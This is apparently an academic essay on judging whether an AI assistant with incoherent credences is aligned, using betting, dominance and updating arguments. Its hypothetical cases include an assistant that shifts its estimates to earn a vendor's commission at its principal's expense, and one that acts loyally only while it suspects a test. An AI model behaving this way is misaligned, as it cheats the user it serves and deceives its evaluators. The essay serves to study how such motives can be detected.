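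A third reply is to evaluate plans or sequences instead of single acts. The assistant may refuse the first ticket so long as it plans to buy the second and carries the plan out. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation Sally has refused Bet A and is now considering Bet B, and in another she was only ever offered Bet B. Her beliefs and the monetary consequences of each choice are the same in both situations, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept Bet B in one but not the other. Some theorists of "resolute choice" hold instead that a rational agent sometimes has to follow its plan even when this doesn't serve its desires at the time. Hedden goes further than Elga. He thinks an agent's options at any moment are only the decisions it can make at that moment, so a sequence of acts can be neither rational nor irrational.

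These arguments concern what an agent can rationally do at a particular time, and they have less force for someone deciding what kind of AI to build. A developer who trains an AI influences how it will behave in both of Sally's situations, so the developer can choose a whole policy even if the AI never can. The principal also has reason to care about policies, because the principal receives the total payoff. But judging the policy then partly means judging the developer's work, and is less informative about what the AI was trying to do when it refused a particular ticket.

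Γ-maximin avoids the problem, as Elga acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Suppose that a Γ-maximin assistant foresees both ticket offers and how it will respond to the second. If it buys the rain ticket, its worst expected result will be −12, and adding the no-rain ticket will raise this to a certain 3, so it will buy that ticket too. If it declines the rain ticket, it will also decline the no-rain ticket, whose worst expected result is −5, and end up with 0. It therefore buys both. This depends on the assistant's foresight. Elga also notes that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, and few principals would want an assistant to spend their money on that.

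### Requiring an undominated policy

In each of these examples, a different course of conduct would have left the principal better off whatever the weather. This suggests judging the AI's policy as a whole. Let $V_s(\pi)$ be the principal's expected utility in state $s$ if the AI follows policy $\pi$. One policy *dominates* another if it gives the principal at least as much in every state and more in at least one. On this proposal, an AI is aligned only if no available policy dominates its own. Refusing both sales dominates selling the two tickets for 65 and 25, and buying both tickets for 72 and 25 dominates refusing them. The evaluator can establish both of these dominance relations without knowing the AI's credences.

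Incoherent credences can produce a dominated policy even without a clever vendor. Suppose the assistant is offered one rain ticket and one no-rain ticket, each at a price that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Its credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, so it buys the first ticket if the price is below 60 and the second if the price is below 20. Averaged over the possible prices, the principal gains 40 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the assistant would gain her 41 if it rained and 1 if it didn't.

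*A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument* generalizes the point. Much like Konek's guidance value, it scores credences by the average result of the choices they lead to. If the decisions the agent might face are varied enough, then for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that do better on average in every state. This is a better objection to incoherence than the possibility of a Dutch book, since credences that lose money on one contrived series of offers might do very well on all the others.

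An undominated policy has a close connection to expected utility. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, studied the procedures that are optimal under some probability distribution, and showed that under certain conditions a statistician loses nothing by considering only these. Results of this kind are called *complete-class theorems*. The simplest version, which *Complete Class* explains, assumes that there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and that the agent can randomize. In that case, if no policy dominates $\pi$, there are weights $w_s \ge 0$ that sum to 1 such that

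$$\sum_s w_s V_s(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_s w_s V_s(\pi') \quad \text{for every available policy } \pi'.$$

The weights form a probability function, and $\pi$ maximizes the principal's expected utility under it.

With two states, we can see why on a graph. Each policy is a point whose horizontal position is the principal's expected utility if it rains and whose vertical position is her expected utility if it doesn't. Because the AI can randomize between any two policies, every point on the line between two achievable points is also achievable, so the achievable points form a convex region. The points that improve on $\pi$ lie above it and to the right. If no policy dominates $\pi$, none of these is achievable, and a straight line through $\pi$ separates them from the achievable region. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states. No achievable point lies beyond the line, so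 no policy scores higher than $\pi$ with those weights. Neither weight can be negative, because the region of improvements extends without limit upward and to the right.

The result depends on the agent being able to randomize. *Complete Class* gives an example with three acts, worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds. Neither the second nor the third act dominates the first, yet no probability function makes the first act best. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the second and third has an expected value of 5.5 in each world, which dominates the first act. If the agent couldn't toss the coin, the first act would be undominated even though it doesn't maximize expected utility under any probability function.

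The theorem needs more assumptions when there are infinitely many states. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) explains that Wald assumed a compact space of possible states (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its own boundary) and a strong form of continuity. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) lists similar conditions, under which some undominated policies are only limits of policies that maximize expected utility. Statisticians have extended the connection between undominated policies and expected utility to more general problems by using sequences of distributions, or "improper" distributions whose total weight is infinite. According to *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021), they still don't fully understand the connection.

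The converse needs a condition even with finitely many states. A policy that maximizes expected utility is sure to be undominated if every state has positive probability, but it can be dominated if some state has probability zero. Suppose an AI is certain it will rain and promises to give away 50 units of its principal's money if it stays dry. The promise maximizes her expected utility under the AI's credences, because they give dry weather zero probability. But not promising dominates it, since she would be equally well off if it rains and better off if it stays dry. So a dominated policy can meet the belief-relative criterion even when the AI's credences are coherent.

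### Why an undominated policy isn't enough

The theorem guarantees that *some* probability function fits an undominated policy, but this function need not resemble the AI's beliefs. In the earlier example, an AI pays 99 of its principal's money for the rain ticket to earn a commission, although its credence in rain is only 0.01. No alternative dominates the purchase, since the principal gains 1 if it rains. The purchase maximizes her expected utility under any function that gives rain a probability of at least 0.99. If the AI treats every other weather bet as though rain were 99% likely, its whole policy will pass.

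The test can even favor the wrong AI, because it detects waste, and an AI with bad motives need not be wasteful. An AI that consistently pursues its commissions may pass, while a sincere assistant that sells the two tickets for 65 and 25 fails.

To exclude the commission-seeker, we could require the policy to maximize expected utility under some probability function that the AI's credences leave open. Suppose again that the assistant's 0.6 and 0.2 are lower bounds, so that the probability of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8. Paying 99 for the rain ticket is misaligned, because no probability in that range makes it best. Buying the ticket for 72 is aligned. Selling the tickets for 65 and 25 is misaligned as a pair, because the first sale is best only if the probability of rain is at most 0.65, and the second only if it is at least 0.75. This requirement applies E-admissibility to policies instead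 of single acts.

The combined test is much better at detecting bad motives, but it still requires deciding which functions an AI's credences leave open, which is difficult. On the lower-bound reading, credences like Cináed's leave none open, so every policy would fail. The test also still fails the sincere assistant that didn't notice how its two sales fitted together.

### Learning new evidence

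A policy also covers what an AI does after it learns something. A coherent agent that learns B should *conditionalize*, which means its new credence in A should be its old credence in "A and B" divided by its old credence in B. If a policy maximizes expected utility under some probability function, then after any observation to which that function gives positive probability, an AI following the policy acts as though it had conditionalized.

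The usual rule for updating on evidence isn't defined for incoherent credences. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 that it will rain and the match will be canceled, 0.4 that it will rain and the match will go ahead, 0.9 that it will rain, and 0.1 that it won't. On learning that it will rain, the agent could calculate its new credence in a cancellation by dividing 0.4 by its credence in rain, 0.9, which gives about 0.44, or by the sum of its credences in the two rainy possibilities, 0.8, which gives 0.5.

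In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) use these numbers for two agents, Jane and Clara. Jane plans to move to 0.5 if she learns that it will rain, and Clara to 0.3. Jane's plan seems to fit their shared credences better. To make this precise, De Bona and Staffel compare the largest guaranteed loss that a bettor could impose on the agent, with a stake of at most 1 on each bet, before and after including the plan. The initial credences allow a loss of 0.1. Jane's plan doesn't change this, while Clara's raises it to 0.23. A plan satisfies what they call *tolerant conditionalization* if it doesn't increase the loss. Here, any new credence from 4/9 to 5/9 qualifies.

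Action-wise evaluation can't distinguish Jane from Clara once they have updated, because both then have coherent credences about the match. Suppose a ticket that pays 100 if the match is canceled costs 40. Jane buys it and Clara declines, and each does what is best by her current credences. But every update that satisfies tolerant conditionalization makes the ticket worth at least 44, so Clara's update must have violated it. If Clara were an AI with its own reason to avoid the purchase, it could shift its credences to suit that reason whenever it learned something and still pass every test of a single decision. An evaluator who compared its updates with its earlier credences might notice.

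Violating tolerant conditionalization wouldn't prove that an agent has bad motives. De Bona and Staffel don't think agents must always follow it, and they think an agent that discovers the source of its incoherence should correct that error even if the correction violates the condition. The condition also allows an agent that learns nothing new but reconsiders its credences to move to any coherent credences whose total difference from the old ones is as small as possible. The purchasing assistant could therefore adopt any credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.8, which again leaves open whether it should buy the ticket for 72.

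## Whether incoherence is itself a form of misalignment

Contradictory credences make it hard to say what an aligned AI would do. Someone might reply that we don't need to say, because an AI with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain is already misaligned. A short argument suggests otherwise:

1. Alignment concerns an AI's motives.
2. Incoherent credences are a failure of knowledge or ability.
3. So incoherent credences aren't misalignment.

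Christiano defines alignment in terms of motives. Someone who used "alignment" to mean doing tasks reliably could reject that definition, and would count incoherence as misalignment whenever it made the AI's work worse. But anyone who accepts the definition should not call an assistant misaligned just because its incoherent credences cost its principal money, any more than they would the assistant that trusted a wrong address on a website.

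Some people who commented on Christiano's post thought this excused too much. One supporter had described the definition as splitting the problem of building good AI into motivation and competence. Another commenter liked the split but objected that it moves crucial and urgent problems into "competence", which suggests that they matter less. These included helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. A critic worried that a well-intentioned AI could mistakenly make sophisticated plans that end in catastrophe for the user. A defender replied that this could happen, but that an AI pursuing the wrong goal seemed a more likely source of disaster.

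The objection is a good reason not to neglect incoherence, but it doesn't show that incoherence is misalignment in Christiano's sense, since a problem can be urgent without being a problem of motives. A developer should prioritize problems by how much harm they could do, whether or not they count as misalignment.

The claim that incoherence is a failure of knowledge or ability is easier to doubt, though it is probably true of most of the incoherence that researchers have measured. For example, a model's forecasts became less coherent after someone mentioned coffee, which is no reason to suspect the model of bad motives. But an AI might leave a contradiction in place because it doesn't care about the person the contradiction will harm, or some other aim might have produced it. The argument also works only if an incoherent AI has definite motives.

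### Contradictions that are cheap to fix

An assistant that cares about its principal should want to fix contradictions that are easy to find and expensive for her. Suppose the purchasing assistant notices, before deciding on the ticket for 72, that its credences sum to 0.8. It expects that if it thinks again, it will settle on a credence in rain of either 0.6 or 0.8, with equal probability. Buying is worth −12 if the credence is 0.6 and 8 if it is 0.8, an average of −2, so without further thought its best option is to decline and get 0. If it thinks again, it will buy only if it settles on 0.8, which gives an expected gain of 4. Thinking again is worth up to 4 units to the principal. If doing so costs her a hundredth of a unit and the assistant doesn't do it, it has passed up an obvious way to help her.

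Christiano applies the same reasoning to asking questions. It doesn't require an AI to make all its beliefs coherent, which may be computationally impossible. But some contradictions are easy to remove, as Andrews and Sarkar found when they put all their questions into one prompt.

A loyal assistant can fail to do this. It may not have noticed the contradiction or may not realize how much is at stake, and such carelessness looks like another limit on competence. The failure is stronger evidence about motives if the assistant is careful elsewhere. If it checks its estimates when the vendor's money is at risk but not when the principal's is, it is clearly able to check.

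The system may also have a good reason not to think again. In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth (2023) considers agents who are unsure how they will react to new information. A theorem by I. J. Good is often taken to show that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off in expectation, but it assumes that the agent is certain that it will update correctly. An agent without that certainty can rationally turn down free information. For example, a teacher may prefer not to know whose paper she is grading.

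The same can be true of reconsidering one's credences. Suppose the assistant thinks it has a chance $r$ of settling on the wrong credence, 0.8 when its evidence supports 0.6 or the reverse. The expected gain from thinking again is now

$$\tfrac12 \times 8(1-r) - \tfrac12 \times 12r = 4 - 10r.$$

If $r$ is above 0.4, the assistant serves its principal better by declining the ticket straight away. Neth also argues that an agent who is unsure how it will update can reasonably make a series of choices that adds up to a sure loss, and compares this to buying insurance. So even a guaranteed loss to the principal doesn't prove that the assistant didn't care about her.

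### Estimates that follow a commission

An AI's credences could also be incoherent because they shift in whatever direction serves another aim. Suppose the assistant has to buy a kettle, which is worth 100 to the principal if it lasts and nothing if it breaks. A plain kettle costs 50. A sponsored kettle costs 55 and pays the assistant's vendor a commission. The evidence about the two is equally good. The assistant has credence 0.6 that any unsponsored kettle with such evidence will last and 0.4 that it will break. For the sponsored kettle, the assistant's credence that it will last rises to 0.8, but its credence that the kettle will break stays at 0.4.

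| Kettle and method | Credences: lasts, breaks | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6, 0.4 | 10 |
| Sponsored, formula applied directly | 0.8, 0.4 | 14 |
| Sponsored, squared-distance repair | 0.7, 0.3 | 15 |
| Sponsored, GKL repair | 0.67, 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Sponsored, without the commission's influence | 0.6, 0.4 | 5 |

The assistant buys the sponsored kettle and passes. It also passes E-admissibility if we read its credences as upper bounds, since the sponsored kettle is then worth between 5 and 25. But the principal has paid 5 extra for a kettle that is no better. All these tests start from the AI's credences, so they can't detect a bad motive that has already affected those credences.

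This assistant would still be disloyal if its credences were coherent. If it had also lowered to 0.2 its credence that the sponsored kettle would break, its credences about that kettle would have been coherent and the purchase would have looked even better, with an expected gain of 25. An AI trained to remove its contradictions could learn to remove them this way, which would make its bias harder to see.

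Unlike an assistant that makes random errors, such an assistant errs in a direction that depends on who pays. If ten sponsored products all get estimates that are too high, chance is a poor explanation, because independent errors that were equally likely to go either way would all go upward only once in 1,024 cases. This shows that the errors are systematic, but not that a motive causes them. Sponsored products might have more flattering descriptions. Or better manufacturers might be more willing to pay commissions, in which case the commission is evidence of quality.

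To rule out these explanations, an evaluator could keep the descriptions the same, assign the commissions at random, and tell the assistant that they were assigned this way. If its estimates still rise for the sponsored products, the commission is influencing them without being evidence about the products. Even then, the word "commission" might just raise any number that follows it, as a remark about a gut feeling of 70% seems to have pulled other forecasts toward 0.7.

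Ward and colleagues' account of intention suggests a further test. If the estimates for sponsored kettles are raised in order to earn the commission, they should stop rising when the vendor gets the same commission whatever the customer buys. They should fall below the estimates for plain kettles when the vendor instead has to pay a fine for each sponsored kettle sold. We would have no reason to expect an ordinary bias to respond to both changes.

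If the developer trained the assistant on sales revenue, the training might have inflated its estimates instead of changing how it chooses. The assistant would then sincerely believe those estimates and choose what looks best for its principal. If its estimates keep shifting to favor whichever product pays a commission, it seems better to call this misalignment, because the system as a whole is pursuing the commission at the principal's expense. One could still call the assistant aligned, since it never decides to put the commission first. A tendency to overrate one brand regardless of who pays is more like an ordinary mistake.

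### Bias and variance in model errors

The difference between errors with a direction and errors that scatter is measurable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

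$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is the researchers' term for the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

"Incoherence" here means variable behavior, not violation of the probability axioms. An assistant that reports credences of 0.6 and 0.2 every time and always makes the same bad purchase has an error-incoherence of 0. An assistant whose credences are coherent on every occasion but change between occasions could score close to 1.

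The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025. They answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repaired software, and responded to questions designed to reveal dangerous tendencies. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into two halves, one with longer reasoning and one with shorter. Variance made up more of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. In a blog post, they call the link between longer tasks and variance their most robust finding.

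As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward a function's lowest point. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, as if they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

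Averaging o4-mini's answers to science questions, with 320 samples per question, reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged but didn't change the bias. Averaging is less useful for an assistant that acts in the world, because the assistant can't take back a purchase and average it with others.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake, which could account for most of the error as models improve. An assistant trained to maximize sales revenue would be an example.

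RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. A nearly perfect model can score as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. He also thinks the paper overstates its results on size, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. He adds that a small model's bias may come from a lack of ability, in which case it is weak evidence of what a highly capable system would pursue.

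The arithmetic supports his point about the measure. In the software tasks, a result counts as 1 if the model's code passes a test and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test in 70% of attempts, the squared bias is $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and the variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so variance makes up 70% of the error. On a single test, variance's share of the error always equals the pass rate, so a model that improved from 70% to 90% would become more "incoherent" on that test. The published scores pool many tests, so they don't simply equal the pass rate. In a reply to RobertM, someone who worked on the paper agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

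In *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a forum writer suggests that the finding about longer reasoning may reflect the questions instead of the models. A short chain of reasoning may make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long chain could support more. Longer attempts at the same question would then end in more varied answers, whatever model produced them.

Even if all the findings hold, they don't establish how many failures are due to bad motives. Bias can come from ignorance, and a system with a consistent aim can still show variance. Suppose there is one good kettle and four sponsored ones, and an assistant always picks a sponsored kettle at random. If we record which kettle it buys and measure the squared error, variance makes up 37.5% of the total. If we record only whether the kettle is sponsored, the variance is zero, because every purchase earns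 the commission. An evaluator therefore has to guess what a hidden aim might be before using the measure to look for it.

We would learn more by testing what makes the failures go away. The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes models that lose track of important information during a long task, models that never look for it, and models that have it and act badly anyway. It proposes repeating the information just before the decision, or giving the model an easy way to ask for it. If either change fixes the behavior, the problem was probably competence. Failures that persist after both changes are more likely to come from bad values, though the post reports no results. The same approach would work for contradictory credences. If an assistant corrects them as soon as someone points them out, it is probably confused, but confusion is a less likely explanation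 if it keeps returning to whichever estimate favors the commission.

### How much disorder attribution survives

These tests assume that an incoherent AI has beliefs and aims that an evaluator can find. If its behavior were disordered enough, there might be no fact about what it believed or what it was trying to do. It would then be neither aligned nor misaligned. Christiano says something similar about an assistant too limited to recognize its principal.

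How much disorder this would take depends partly on how much we can infer from disorderly choices. Savage's theorem recovers an agent's probabilities and utilities only if its preferences are very orderly. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, gets by with much less, using only simple gambles with two outcomes. If a gamble gives $o_1$ when $P$ is true and $o_2$ when it isn't, the agent's credence in $P$ is

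$$c(P) = \frac{U(\text{gamble}) - U(o_2)}{U(o_1) - U(o_2)}.$$

For example, an assistant that values a ticket paying 100 on rain at 60 has credence 0.6 in rain.

Elliott's agents needn't maximize expected utility in more complicated choices. They can be less than certain of logical truths, or more confident of a claim than of something it entails. The theorem could therefore apply to the assistant that had credence 0.6 in rain but only 0.25 in heavy rain and 0.25 in light rain, as long as its credences in each claim and that claim's negation summed to 1.

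However, the theorem requires those two credences to sum to 1, and 0.6 and 0.2 don't. They must sum to 1 because a bet on no rain is also a gamble on rain, with the outcomes reversed. Suppose a ticket pays 0 if it rains and 100 if it doesn't, and the assistant values it at 20. The formula then gives a credence in rain of $(20-100)/(0-100) = 0.8$, but the other ticket gave 0.6. This breaks an axiom that requires all gambles on the same proposition to imply the same credence.

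Elliott considers that axiom the least plausible of all as a description of real people, and shows that dropping it leaves an interval covering every credence implied by the agent's gambles, here 0.6 to 0.8. We got the same range by treating the assistant's numbers as lower bounds, but Elliott interprets it more cautiously. The assistant may have imprecise credences, or it may have one precise credence somewhere in the interval and value gambles inconsistently. Either way, we can still attribute beliefs to it, but less exactly.

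Neth permits disorder in a different place. The method starts from comparisons, on the principle that someone who wants a prize will prefer to bet on the more probable event. If these comparisons are orderly and the agent can compare enough events, they determine a single probability function, however irrational its other preferences are. In one experiment that Neth describes, people chose between two lotteries:

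- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96

Most chose the second, although for any given amount, the first is at least as likely to pay that much or more. These people surely still had beliefs about their chances. Likewise, an assistant that made this choice for its principal could still have definite credences and be trying to help her.

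But the method excludes credences like the purchasing assistant's. Suppose the assistant can also bet on a wheel that stops on red with chance 0.7 and on black with chance 0.3, and its credences match these chances. It would rather bet on red than on rain, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. Any probability function that ranks red above rain must also rank no rain above black. Yet the assistant would rather bet on black than on no rain, because 0.3 is more than 0.2. No probability function fits both preferences, and Neth deliberately sets such agents aside.

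Whether an agent like this has no credences or has credences we can't measure depends on what credences are. Neth distinguishes *constructivism*, the view that having a credence is having certain preferences, from *realism*, the view that preferences are only evidence of credences. A constructivist could say that there is no fact about what a very disordered agent believes, while a realist could say only that its choices don't reveal what it believes. Elliott doubts that preferences alone determine an agent's credences, because beliefs also respond to evidence and reasoning. An evaluator might therefore learn something about an AI's beliefs from how its answers change when it reads a forecast.

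An agent can be too incoherent for us to attribute aims to it. In Elliott's view, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is indifferent about everything else, has preferences but plausibly no utilities. He also thinks an agent is probably too irrational to measure if it believes two propositions are equivalent but doesn't come close to treating them alike. For example, an assistant might regard "rain" and "wet weather" as the same thing but value tickets on them at completely unrelated prices. The assistants in our examples are nowhere near this incoherent. An AI could also be this incoherent in some areas but not others, so that it had clear aims about money and none about anything else.

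Neth's method offers another way to look for motivated credences. One of its axioms requires that the prize not affect which event an agent chooses to bet on. An evaluator could have the assistant bet on which of two kettles will last, first with a prize for the principal and then with a prize for the vendor. If the assistant changes kettles, its estimates may depend on who gets the prize. If it has no preference between the kettles when the principal would get the prize, but prefers one when the vendor would, it may place no value on the principal winning.

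### Permissive and strict interpretations

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that intent alignment seems to depend on how we interpret an algorithm, not only on the algorithm. Incoherence makes this problem worse, because an interpreter who is allowed to attribute contradictory beliefs to a system can excuse nearly anything it does.

Suppose an AI sells the rain ticket for 65 and the no-rain ticket for 25, as in the earlier example, so that its principal is certain to lose 10. Suppose also that it made both sales because its vendor receives a fee for each. A permissive interpreter can still say that the AI had credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, priced each ticket accordingly, and did its best for the principal. No coherent credences could excuse both sales, but if we allow incoherent ones, even a guaranteed loss is compatible with loyalty.

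A strict interpreter attributes only coherent credences. No coherent credence in rain makes both sales good for the principal, so the disloyal AI fails, but so does a loyal assistant that really has credences of 0.6 and 0.2 and makes the same two sales. Worse, an interpreter who looks for an aim that fits the assistant's behavior will find that it made as many sales as it could, and may conclude that it was working for the vendor.

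The two AIs have done exactly the same thing, so no interpretation of these sales alone can be right about both. They differ in what they would do if the situation changed:

| Change | Loyal but muddled | Working for the fee |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor no longer gets a fee | Still sells | Has no reason to sell |
| The vendor gets a fee only when the AI refuses to sell | Still sells | Refuses |
| Someone points out that the two sales together lose 10 | Stops | Sells if it can get away with it |

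Attributing an odd belief to an AI, like attributing any other belief, requires evidence apart from the choice that the belief would excuse, such as a known defect in how the AI handles certain questions. An AI that suspects it is being tested may behave loyally until the test is over, so the evaluator can't rely on one or two trials. But if the AI's behavior over many trials fits neither column, nor any other stable description, it is reasonable to say that the AI wasn't trying to do anything in particular.

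### Incoherence about what the principal wants

The belief-relative criterion treats beliefs about the principal like any other beliefs. An AI might have credence 0.6 that she prefers apples and 0.2 that she prefers oranges, with no third possibility, and we could apply the same repairs and credal sets as we would to its beliefs about rain. But beliefs about the principal still differ from other beliefs in some ways that matter for alignment.

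One is that the AI can usually ask her. With the payoffs from the earlier fruit example, asking is worth 0.95. If we reconcile the AI's credences to any value from 0.6 to 0.8, buying apples without asking is worth at most 0.8. So the AI should ask, and we don't need to decide which repair is correct. The argument from care is therefore stronger here than in the weather case, where an assistant may be unable to resolve its contradiction before it must act.

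Another difference is that beliefs about her wishes determine what the AI is aiming at. An assistant that is muddled about rain can still be trying to make her money, but if it is muddled about whether she wants money, we can say only that it is trying to do what she wants, and even that may be unclear. The critic who complained about interpretation also asked how to distinguish an AI that is wrong about what the user wants from one that is optimizing something unrelated.

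It is reasonable to draw the line at whether the AI's picture of her wishes responds to evidence about them. An assistant that believes contradictory things about her taste in fruit, but switches to oranges when she says she prefers them, is acting on a hypothesis about her, though a confused one. An assistant that keeps buying apples whatever she says is not, even if it describes its goal as "what she wants" and its credences are coherent.

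Motivated errors about what the user wants are also harder to catch than errors about whether it will rain tomorrow, which anyone can check. An assistant that wrongly believes she wants the sponsored kettle may be able to talk her into wanting it, and its belief will then look correct. The commenter who worried about moving urgent problems into "competence" was thinking partly of this kind of manipulation. An evaluator should therefore compare the assistant's beliefs with what the user wanted before it spoke to her.

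Finally, the principal's own preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose she prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. An assistant could be certain of all three facts and have coherent credences, but the criterion would still fail because no utility function $U_H$ represents her preferences. The AI's beliefs wouldn't be at fault. If the assistant acted on each preference in turn and charged her a little for every exchange, she would end up with the fruit she started with and less money. An assistant that was trying to help would warn her of this before making the exchanges.
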